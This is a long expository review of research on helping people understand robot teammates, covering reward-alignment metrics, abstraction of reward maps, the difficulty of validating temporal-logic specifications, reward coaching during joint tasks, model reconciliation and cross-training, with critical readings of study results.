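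Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, later used a version that avoids this problem:

1 − (best reward − person's reward) ÷ (best reward − worst possible reward)

If the worst route in the time allowed earns −16, the person who drives through the mud now scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The new score always lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on how badly the robot could do. If a longer time limit let the worst route earn −106, the same mistake would score 0.99, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

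The 2021 plan was to total the two feature scores and the two behaviour scores separately, then add the totals for an overall score. In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) tested four measures on people and used factor analysis to look for scores that rise and fall together as if they had a common cause. The analysis produced two components, according to Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023). *Feature alignment* is how closely the person's features and weights match the robot's. *Policy alignment* is how closely the behaviour they would choose matches the robot's. The behaviour measures had weaker links to their component than the feature measures had to theirs. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah think this is because people find it hard to work out the best course of action from a reward function.

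This makes a single overall score risky. A person could do well on features and badly on behaviour, and a middling total would hide the difference. Policy alignment matters more for someone working beside the robot, because they have to know where it will go.

Some behavioural tests don't require people to plan. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a person's ranking of whole trajectories with the reward function's ranking. The comparison is meant to check whether the reward function captures what the person wants, but it could also show how well a person has understood a robot's objective.

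### Full information and its cost

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), also by Sanneman and Shah, compares a broad range of these explanations using reward functions with different numbers of features. With more features, people understood less and reported a higher workload. Direct reward information worked well regardless of the number of features, which goes against the 2021 prediction that policy-space explanations would do better once the reward function became complex.

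Full or nearly full information was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information. When there were many features, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

The demonstrations may have been a weak comparison. In the 2021 plan, Sanneman and Shah intended to show people only the best and worst trajectories, as a simple baseline, whereas Huang and colleagues and Lee had searched for the scenes that would reveal most about the weights. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people can use a list of weights than that a list outperforms a well-designed series of demonstrations.

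Sanneman's thesis extends the comparison to people doing other tasks while they receive the explanation, and to teams with different numbers of robots. Across the experiments, more direct and complete information tended to require more work from the person. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the user. "Rough ground" would be a poor abstraction for the delivery robot if the robot crossed gravel freely but avoided mud.

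People also gave better ratings to scenarios with more robots, though these ratings didn't test understanding. Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones.

### How much detail to leave out

In those studies, a researcher had to choose by hand which features to combine. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah wanted a program to do this, and to measure how much each abstraction simplifies and distorts the reward function.

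They start with a reward for each of the 25 squares in a grid and divide the squares into regions. The person sees a map of the regions instead of the individual rewards. *Complexity* is the amount of information, in bits, that the regions preserve about the individual squares. One region covering the whole grid has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal regions have 1 bit and eight equal regions have 3. *Distortion* is the average squared error of the best guess at a square's reward based only on its region.

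In a constructed example, four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. If the two good squares form one region and the two bad squares form the other, the best guesses are 0.9 and −0.9. Each guess is off by 0.1, so the distortion is 0.01. If each region instead combines a good square with its opposite, the best guess is 0 everywhere and the distortion is 0.82. Both maps have a complexity of 1 bit, but only the first is useful, because it separates the good squares from the bad ones.

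To find good maps, the researchers used the *information bottleneck*, a standard method that looks for the regions that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z)

Here X is the square, Z is its region and Y is its reward. I(Y; Z) is how much the region reveals about the reward, and I(X; Z) is the complexity. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity, so a higher β produces fewer, larger regions.

Good maps become less distorted as they become more complex, which would make it hard to separate the effects of complexity and distortion. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah therefore also made deliberately unhelpful maps, such as vertical stripes that had little to do with the reward. They showed people maps with one to eight regions and asked them to rank features by importance, draw the best route and complete the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire.

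Fifty-one people did the grid task, in which the reward either fell steadily with distance from one square or varied at random. Another 47 did a colour task, in which they collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 45 people in each. The correlations were:

| Task and reward | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and route score | Complexity and workload |
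|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward falls with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random reward | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped reward | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The ranking results are strong, but partly because of the experiment's design. Someone given a map of meaningless stripes has no way to learn the ranking, so a bad map was bound to give a low score. The correlation mainly shows that people could read the good maps.

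The evidence on workload is weaker. Only one of the four correlations was significant on its own. When the researchers combined both kinds of reward within each task and accounted for differences between people, more complex maps were associated with significantly higher workload in both the grid and colour tasks.

The route scores are more relevant to a robot's partner. In the grid task, the map lay over the same grid that people had to cross, and accurate maps helped them find good routes. In the colour task, the chart was separate, so people had to look up each colour before planning a route. Accurate charts still helped them rank the features, but did not significantly improve their routes. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah suggest that this extra step was part of the reason. They also note that some people found the best route by luck, which would weaken any correlation.

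### Why the score sheet did badly

The finding that direct reward information works seems to conflict with Morris and colleagues' table-clearing pilot, where the score-sheet group was worst at identifying the team's strategy. The pilot was tiny, but Lee's participants also predicted routes poorly from a list of weights.

One possible explanation is that a joint reward function is harder to use. If each partner can take a duck, a lego or nothing, there are nine combinations at each step, and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 sequences over three steps. Many of these are impossible or pointless, but the reader has to work out which. With the delivery robot, comparing two or three routes is usually enough. This difference may well have made the score sheet harder to use, but it can't explain Lee's result, because those games had only one robot.

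Differences in the tests probably matter more. Half of the overall score in Sanneman and Shah's 2021 plan comes from questions about features and weights, which someone who has just read the weights can answer from memory. Morris and colleagues asked people to identify a strategy, and Lee asked them to draw routes, both of which require planning. People who have read the reward function could therefore do well on Sanneman and Shah's tests and still do badly on the other two.

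In the colour task, for example, people learned which features were worth more but did not reliably use this to choose better routes. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah draw on a model of situation awareness that separates noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A score sheet provides the facts, but people have to project what will happen while they play the game, whereas a demonstration shows them some of it.

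The comparisons also differed. A list of weights would seem more effective when compared with a couple of unselected trajectories than with Lee's full course, which included tests and corrections.

The conflict is therefore probably smaller than it looks. A short list of weights is a good way to show people which features matter in a robot's reward function, and in what order. There is much less evidence that it helps them predict the robot's behaviour, especially if its best action depends on a partner's. To test this properly, researchers would have to give people the same kind of list for one robot and for a pair, and measure their knowledge of the features separately from their ability to predict behaviour.

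### What a written rule guarantees

A list of weights is a clumsy way to express a hard limit, such as a ban on entering the fire lane. Engineers often write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. A computer can check behaviour against these rules, and each rule translates exactly into ordinary words.

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, applies to quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. Two of its operators are G, for "globally", which means that something holds throughout a period, and F, for "finally", which means that it holds at least once. A specification for the delivery robot might be:

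G[0,60](distance to fire lane > 1) ∧ F[0,60](distance to dock < 2)

For the next 60 seconds, the robot must stay more than one metre from the fire lane, and (∧) at some moment it must come within two metres of the dock.

Each half is easy enough to read once the symbols are familiar, but it is harder to see that the whole specification doesn't guarantee a delivery. The robot could obey it by reaching the dock after ten seconds and driving away again, or by arriving without the parcel. Checking that a specification ensures what people want is called *validation*, and it requires the reader to think about everything the rules allow.

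Many researchers have described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position in a grid game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. In each of 30 cases, participants decided whether blue would always win, whether no plan could satisfy the specification, or whether the specification allowed blue to lose.

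Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Picking one of the three answers at random would score about 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50 per cent, because half the specifications were valid.

People tended to judge specifications valid. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large (d = 0.82 and d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is dangerous in anyone approving a robot, because it leads them to miss failures.

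Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. People tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols in the formulas were not the main difficulty. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either.

People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better (ρ = 0.28). But those who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right.

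### Making people show their working

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people explore what the rules allow. They recruited 55 people and used a simpler game, in which a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going next to a red player. Participants only had to say whether blue would always win, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

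The control group only had to answer. In the other two groups, people had to support each answer by drawing paths that obeyed the rules. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" and one losing path to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
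| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent and added little or nothing to their accuracy. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Scores were higher than in the 2023 study, but the game was different and there was one fewer wrong answer to choose from, so the increase doesn't show that people had become better at the task.

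The paths help explain why the exercise didn't work. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths people drew broke the rules. When a specification was valid, people who drew lawful paths were more likely to answer correctly. When it was invalid, lawful paths were more common with wrong answers than with right ones. Someone could understand the rules, draw three winning paths that obeyed them, and wrongly conclude that every lawful path would win. Others reached the right answer with a losing path that broke the rules.

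One participant used a better strategy and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant only had to check whether the robot would reach the goal in time. Validating the rules this way means searching for a single bad case, and finding three good cases doesn't replace that search. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than experts in logic.

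Feedback may at least have made the task more bearable. Fourteen people said afterwards that the task was confusing or frustrating, and only one of them was in the group with feedback. The program gave hints when it rejected a path and let people try again, which may have helped.

### Understanding one rule at a time

People do better when the question is narrower. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a related language without STL's measured quantities. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, the participants tended to do well when translating formulas into English but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. Common errors included misunderstanding "finally", leaving out operators and adding ones that didn't belong.

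Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these people were also better at judging whether a single sequence of events obeyed a formula than the team's own participants had been at judging whether every lawful plan would win. These people still had more trouble spotting sequences that broke the formula than ones that obeyed it. Their training and the smaller number of possible answers may partly explain their advantage.

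People may not need training to understand simple statements. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a system that lets people describe a behaviour in a simple form of temporal logic and see videos of the agent doing it. People with no training in logic could match queries with descriptions in words, and they improved with practice. Some had difficulty with the part of a query that restricts what happens between the start and the end, which is the part most like a rule the robot must not break.

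A co-worker and a supervisor need different things from the same specification. The co-worker mostly needs to know that the robot will stay out of the fire lane, which one rule in plain words can tell them. The supervisor who approves the robot has to know whether all the rules together prevent every serious failure, and people were poor at judging this even when the rules were in English. Neither can work out the robot's exact route from the rules alone, because the rules only exclude some routes and the robot's preferences decide among the rest.

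The person who writes the rules can also get them wrong. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people wrote specifications for how objects should be arranged, and most of their ratings indicated that these did not capture what they meant. Specifications that a program inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable than those they wrote in a formal language or in ordinary words. A partner who understands a rule perfectly may therefore still misjudge what its author wanted.

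Demonstrations could help with validation too, if they showed what the rules permit instead of what the robot normally does. Hurley and colleagues propose having software find varied paths that only just satisfy a specification and show them to the person checking it. On one such path, the delivery robot might touch the edge of the dock area and drive off with the parcel still on board.

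## A robot that interrupts to say which rule is at stake

People who read a full set of rules in advance tend to overlook ways a plan can obey them and still fail. A robot working beside them could instead point out one rule when they are about to break it. Lee's lessons also corrected people's mistakes, but in a separate teaching phase before the work began. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) built a robot that corrects its partner during the job, using a method they call Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE).

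### Finding the missing piece

RARE assumes that when a partner makes a bad move, they are planning well but don't know part of the reward function. The robot has the complete function and uses the partner's moves to infer which part they are missing. This is inverse reinforcement learning, but the robot uses it to change what the person knows.

The robot divides the reward function into components and marks each one as known or unknown to the partner. For every combination of markers, it computes the policy of someone who pursues only the components marked as known. It then uses a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for modeling sequences of observations, to calculate how probable the partner's moves would be under each policy.

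Tabrez and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a reward of 10 in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. Reaching either corner ends the task. With two components, there are four possible partners:

| Rewards the partner knows about | Where they would go |
|---|---|
| Both | Top right |
| Only the 100 | Top right |
| Only the 10 | Top left |
| Neither | Nowhere in particular |

A partner who heads left probably doesn't know about the 100 points, and will finish with 10. The robot simulates telling them about the other corner. They would go there and score 100, so the correction is worth 90 points. When several components are missing, the robot simulates adding each one separately and picks the one that leads to the highest score.

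A partner who heads right reveals less about whether they know of the 10 points, because they would go right either way. The robot doesn't need to find out, since mentioning the 10 points wouldn't change where they go.

Talking also takes time, so the robot has to decide whether a correction is worth an interruption. Tabrez and colleagues model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision process in which part of the state, here what the partner knows, is hidden. The robot can continue its physical work or speak. Speaking doesn't advance the task, but it changes one marker from "no" to "yes". Suppose the team loses 5 points for each interruption. Telling the partner about the 100 points then gains 85 overall, while telling a partner already heading for the 100 points about the 10 points loses 5. If the robot speaks, it fills in a template that names the partner's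 intended action, the failure it would lead to and the reward or rule responsible.

The method has some weaknesses even on paper. To turn the probabilities into a belief about the partner, Tabrez and colleagues propose this formula:

weight of candidate i = e^(Lᵢ) ÷ (e^(L₁) + e^(L₂) + …)

Lᵢ is the probability of the partner's moves under candidate i. The paper describes the weights as proportional to these probabilities, but the formula makes the weights more equal than that. If the moves have a probability of 0.8 under one candidate and 0.1 under the only other, Bayes' rule with equal starting beliefs gives the first candidate a weight of 89 per cent, while the formula gives it 67 per cent. A robot that used the formula would be slow to recognise even a fairly obvious gap in its partner's knowledge.

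Searching for a single missing piece of information can also fail. Suppose two shortcuts each cross a fire lane, and the partner doesn't know that either lane is off limits. If the robot mentions only one lane, the partner will take the other shortcut and break the other rule. Neither correction helps by itself, so the search finds nothing worth saying.

### A colour Sudoku with a robot arm

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people from a university, who each played a colour version of Sudoku with a Sawyer factory robot. Each person and the robot filled a board of 36 squares with blocks in six colours. No row could contain the same colour twice, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. Each player filled the three rows on their own side, starting with the nearest, so they met in the middle, where each player's blocks limited the other's choices. Neither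 player could move a block after placing it.

In this game, a player can place a block that obeys both rules but makes the puzzle impossible several moves later. The robot had all the solutions, so it could spot these mistakes. Before placing a block, the player had to put it in a staging area and answer a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt.

The robot interrupted twenty people who were about to make a fatal move. It told ten of them only that the move would lead to failure, and it told the other ten that and which rule they would eventually have to break. The remaining six people never made a fatal move, so the robot never interrupted them.

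Eight of the ten games with bare warnings ended in failure, compared with two of the ten where the warnings came with reasons. Tabrez and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference and don't report a statistical test of it. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.02.

The robot warned both groups before the damage was done, but some people went ahead anyway and failed the game. Those who had heard warnings without reasons said they didn't believe them, because the move looked valid. One complained that the robot was "not giving me the reasons why the move was wrong". Of the two people who failed despite hearing a reason, one had been too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot said, and the other had started to see the robot as a competitor.

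People who heard reasons rated the robot as more helpful than did those who heard bare warnings (p < 0.009) or were never interrupted (p = 0.013). They also rated it as more intelligent than the uninterrupted group did (p = 0.003), but not significantly more intelligent than the bare-warning group did (p = 0.225). The uninterrupted group is a poor baseline for both ratings, since its members made no fatal mistakes and so never needed the robot's help.

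Tabrez and colleagues did not test what anyone knew about the rules or rewards after the game, so it is unclear what the reasons taught people. Everyone had learned the rules beforehand and solved one-move puzzles to show that they understood them, so their mistakes probably came from not looking far enough ahead. RARE assumes that people don't make planning errors like this. A reason could still have helped by showing them where to look, and one player reported learning to "think of moves ahead".

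The reasons may simply have made people more willing to obey. The players' comments are mostly about trust, and either explanation fits the failure rates. A third group that heard a confident but irrelevant reason would have helped separate the two explanations.

RARE also can't detect a reward the person has imagined. If someone in the muddy yard believes there is a bonus for stacking parcels neatly, none of the robot's candidate reward functions includes it. The robot would have to attribute the neat stacking to a gap in the person's knowledge, and might correct something they already knew. The number of candidates is also a problem because it doubles with each component. Ten components give 1,024 candidates, and twenty give more than a million.

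### Correct choices without the reason

Tabrez's later work does test what people know. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) describes SPEAR, a successor to RARE designed for larger problems. In one example, a person is trying to leave a burning building. SPEAR simulates the route the person would take, finds the dangerous places along it, and chooses the set of phrases that covers those places with the lowest total penalty. Phrases that would also deter the person from taking the safe route are penalized.

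The phrases can be deliberately imprecise. A visitor may not know where Conference Room 3 is, but will understand that "the north half of the building is on fire". They may then wrongly think some safe corridors are burning, but they will still get out. When 12 AI and robotics researchers compared explanations for five tasks, nine said they would prefer the imprecise kind for future tasks.

In a second study, 38 people completed five tasks online, including crossing a grid and planning a fire rescue. Half received information about rewards, such as which coloured cells to avoid. The others received step-by-step instructions written by the language model GPT-4. The average results were:

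| Measure | Reward information | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which people had correct knowledge (out of 5) | 4.11 | 1.82 |
| Tasks on which people made the correct choice (out of 5) | 4.31 | 4.74 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.83 | 4.66 |
| Mental load (1–7) | 3.56 | 2.73 |

Only the differences in knowledge (p < 0.0001) and trust (p = 0.009) were significant. The knowledge result is unsurprising, because instructions such as "move one cell to your right" don't mention the hazards. But it shows that people can make nearly every choice correctly without knowing why it is correct. The people given instructions would presumably need new ones if the task changed, but the study didn't test this.

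### When the partners have different maps

A person may know exactly what a robot is trying to do and still be surprised by its route, because the two have different information about the world. *Model reconciliation* means explaining a plan by correcting differences between the robot's model of the task and the person's. These differences can concern goals, abilities or the surroundings.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested this in a simulated search and rescue operation. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has an old one. In a constructed example, the commander's map shows an open corridor that takes 5 minutes and a second corridor, blocked by rubble, that would take 7. In fact the first corridor has collapsed and the second is clear. A storeroom elsewhere has also collapsed.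 The robot sensibly takes the second corridor, and can explain this in several ways:

- A *plan patch* corrects only the facts that the plan's own actions depend on. It says that the second corridor is clear, so the commander can see that the plan will work but not why the robot rejected the shorter route.
- A *minimally complete* explanation gives the fewest facts that make the plan the best one on the commander's map. It mentions both corridors.
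- A *model patch* gives every difference, including the storeroom.

The robot could also avoid having to explain itself by taking whichever workable route looks best on the commander's map. Chakraborti and colleagues call this an *explicable* plan. In their scenarios, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Explicable plans needed none, but their cost was 16, nearly three times that of the best plans.

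In one experiment, people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking up a teammate's map. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the teammate's map and their own. Another ten, told to say as little as necessary, mostly gave minimally complete explanations, which include only the differences needed to explain the plan. Both groups agreed more strongly that these corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some people also compared a plan's cost with that of other routes.

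In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked usually judged correctly.

This result is less impressive for the two fuller kinds of explanation. They always accompanied an optimal plan, so anybody who took a fuller explanation as a sign of a good plan would have been right. The plan patches are better evidence, because some of them didn't prove that the plan was optimal, and people usually noticed. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased, but every group received explanations, so the increase may have come from watching the robot produce sensible plans.

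Even when the plan was the best one on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. So a robot that stays silent whenever its partner has all the relevant facts may leave the partner unsure.

These explanations start with a known difference between the models, because the robot had the commander's map and, unlike RARE, didn't have to infer a person's model from behaviour. The experiments varied only the map, so they don't show that people would learn as easily about a change in the robot's goals or abilities.

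### A scout with a faulty camera

The Sudoku robot was always right, so its partners could safely believe it. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) studied what happens when a robot is sometimes wrong. Their simulated robot scouted eight buildings in a town and declared each one safe or dangerous. Its human teammate then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again.

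Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people online and analysed data from 202, each of whom completed three missions. The robot was always right for about half of them, while for the rest its faulty camera sometimes missed armed men. Some robots gave only a verdict, and others added what their chemical sensor and camera had detected, the readings from those two sensors and a microphone, or a confidence level, such as 78 per cent.

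The averages for the robot with the faulty camera were:

| Explanation | Missions completed | Correct decisions about gear | Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Two sensors | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Three sensors | 93.7% | 87.0% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Confidence level | 97.0% | 91.9% | 6.15 | 5.51 |

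The last two explanations were significantly better than the first two on every measure in the table. Readings from the chemical sensor and camera might show that the camera was unreliable, but they left people unsure whenever it reported no danger. The microphone could pick up a suspicious conversation in the same building, and the confidence level fell when the readings conflicted. Both gave people a reason to put on the gear even if the robot declared the building safe.

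When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to trust, understanding or performance. People may have given little attention to the reasons for advice that was never wrong.

These results suggest that an explanation helps most when the partner can use it to decide what to do next. They are weaker evidence about whether people understood the robot. Wang and colleagues point out that people who saw confidence levels felt they understood the robot's decision-making, even though a percentage gave them no information about the camera. They could decide when to doubt the robot without knowing what was wrong with it. People also said they understood the robot better when it was always right than when its camera was faulty, which suggests that these ratings partly measured how well the task had gone.

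The comparison also has some flaws. Wang and colleagues added the two successful explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version had failed to improve performance. All 18 people they excluded for incomplete data were in groups that received explanations, so people who disliked reading the explanations may have dropped out.

### When people reject the correction

*Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found much more resistance to corrections that come with a reason than the gap between the two Sudoku groups might suggest. In the study, 98 people worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot, to identify a sequence of coloured balls in boxes. Each person saw where the balls were, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were away, an experimenter secretly swapped two of the balls.

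The robot inferred the outdated belief of 50 people and told them that the balls had moved, but only eight accepted this. It followed the mistaken instructions of the other 48 people. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how competent they thought it was.

Some people said that the robot's correction made them suspicious, or that they trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several wanted a fuller explanation of what had happened. Hellou and colleagues suggest having the robot say that it saw the experimenter swap the balls while the person was out of the room.

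Whether people could check the robot's reason may explain some of the difference between the studies. A Sudoku player who hears that a row will end up with two red blocks can look at the board and trace the problem. Hellou's participants couldn't see into the boxes, so they had to choose between trusting the robot and trusting their own memory.

### Wording and timing

In most of these systems, the robot speaks from templates that a programmer wrote. More recent projects use language models to find the relevant difference between the partners and put it into words. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. The user might ask why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". The language model matches these words to the robot's records and searches for the cause.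 The records may not include this kind of object, or the robot may not have located one, may have no training for the action, or may first need to do something else, such as open a door.

Someone who only watched the arm couldn't tell these four causes apart. The user can also reply. If the robot says the microwave is closed and the user says it is open, the system updates the robot's records.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, with three runs of each. It correctly explained every case of a missing object, but only 79 per cent of the cases in which the robot had to do something else first. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, the model sometimes mistook a cabinet labelled with an IKEA product name for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the score to 92 per cent. The system's suggestions for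 fixing problems were right 78 per cent of the time. One of the researchers and the same language model judged the answers, and no users have tested whether the explanations help. The model was small and dated from 2025, so a current model might avoid some of these mistakes.

In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the assumption that either partner starts with all the relevant facts. When the two disagree, a language model identifies which facts are missing and who needs them. If the human lacks a fact, the robot states it and asks them to repeat it back, which would at least show whether they had heard it. The paper describes an experiment about preparing a dinner party but reports no results.

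*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that uses a language model to explain its actions. Five graduate students did a building task with it, and they needed fewer steps and reported more trust than with two other versions of the robot. But the main comparison concerned how well the robot inferred the student's goal, so the study doesn't show what the explanations contributed.

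Better wording won't help if the robot talks at the wrong time. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had people play a fast cooking game with a simulated partner that could announce what it was about to do. Constant announcements overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Fernandes and Sardinha limited the announcements to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the human was in the way, and spaced them at least six seconds apart.

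Even then, the 24 people who received announcements scored 114.2 on average, compared with 125.0 for the 14 who didn't. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136), and most of the players were experienced gamers who may not have needed the help. Several people who received the announcements as text didn't notice them until later rounds. The partner also sometimes announced one job and then switched to another, so anyone who believed the announcement would have expected the wrong move.

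## Learning by working alongside the robot

People can learn about a robot by working with it, for instance when it waits for them, drops something or pulls in the opposite direction. Human teams sometimes prepare for a job by swapping roles, so that each member learns what the others' work involves. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried this with a person and a factory robot.

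### Swapping jobs with a drilling robot

The person placed screws in three positions, and the robot drilled them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next.

Nikolaidis and Shah model the job as a Markov decision process in which the transitions describe what the person is likely to do next. The robot's policy represents its own role, and the transitions represent its idea of the person's role. Training takes place in a virtual workshop and alternates between two phases:

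1. In the *forward phase*, the person places screws and the robot drills according to its current policy. The robot records what the person does in each situation and updates the transition probabilities.
2. In the *rotation phase*, the person drills and the robot places screws the way it expects the person to. Whatever the person does in a situation, the robot adds a fixed bonus to its reward for doing the same there. It then computes a new policy.

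Suppose the robot assumes that, after the first screw, the person is equally likely to place another or wait, and gives this assumption the weight of four imaginary observations, two of each action. If the person then places another screw in each of three rounds, the robot's estimate of the probability of that action rises from 2/4 to 5/7, or 71 per cent.

The rotation phase could teach the person as well as the robot. The person does the robot's job and watches the robot do theirs the way it expects them to. If it waits at a point where they never would, they can tell that its expectations are wrong.

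Thirty-six participants first described how they preferred to do the job, and the researchers gave the robot a clearly different starting policy. One group swapped roles with the robot. The comparison group always placed the screws and marked each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, and a standard learning algorithm turned the marks into a policy. Everyone then did the job with a real robot.

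After training, Nikolaidis and Shah measured agreement by showing each person every stage of the job and asking what that person and the robot should do next. The score was the share of the robot's drilling actions for which the person's choice matched the robot's policy.

| Measure | Swapped roles | Marked the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement about the robot's actions | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Time with both moving at once | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
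| Time the person stood idle | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Time the robot stood idle | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |
| Trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time (1–5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

All these differences were significant. The times come from the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Nikolaidis and Shah say that swapping roles cut people's idle time by 41 per cent, but their averages give a cut of 29 per cent. (The comparison group's idle time was 41 per cent longer.)

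The agreement score doesn't show who adapted to whom. After swapping roles, the robot had seen the person do its job and could copy them, whereas it could learn only what not to do from a "bad" mark. Twenty-eight of the 36 people kept their original preference throughout, although the robot had started with a different one, so most of the agreement probably came from the robot learning about the person. The robot's uncertainty about the person's next action also fell further after cross-training (p = 0.04), but this too measures the robot's knowledge.

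The idle times are slightly better evidence of what people learned. Some people waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next, while others had to wait because the robot had learned the wrong order. Nikolaidis and Shah don't report how many people waited for each reason.

### When a bad round is worth it

The drilling robot could change its policy to suit its partner, but a robot that can't lift a heavy object can't adapt in this way, so its partner has to learn about the limitation. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) work out when the robot should let its partner discover this, even if the team loses points.

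The researchers describe the job as a repeated game in which both partners receive the same payoff. The robot knows the payoff for every pair of actions, while the person has their own, possibly mistaken, idea of the payoffs. In each round the robot chooses first, and the person plays the *best response*, the action they believe will give the highest payoff. In the version tested on people, the person then has a probability α of learning the true payoffs for the action the robot took, but learns nothing about its other actions.

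In a constructed example, the robot has one action that the person already knows how to respond to, and the team earns 5 points a round with it. Another action would earn 8, but the person doesn't yet know the right response, so the first attempt earns 0. If one failure is enough to teach the person, the totals are:

| Rounds | Robot keeps to the known action | Robot reveals the other action first |
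|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 72 |

Revealing the better action gives a higher total in games of three or more rounds if the person learns from the first failure, but people don't always do so. If the person doesn't learn in a three-round game and the robot notices, its best choice is to return to the known action and finish with 10. The expected total from revealing is then 16α + 10(1 − α), where α is the probability that the person learns. This is more than 15 only if α is above 5/6. In a short job, the robot should therefore risk the failure only if its partner is very likely to learn from it.

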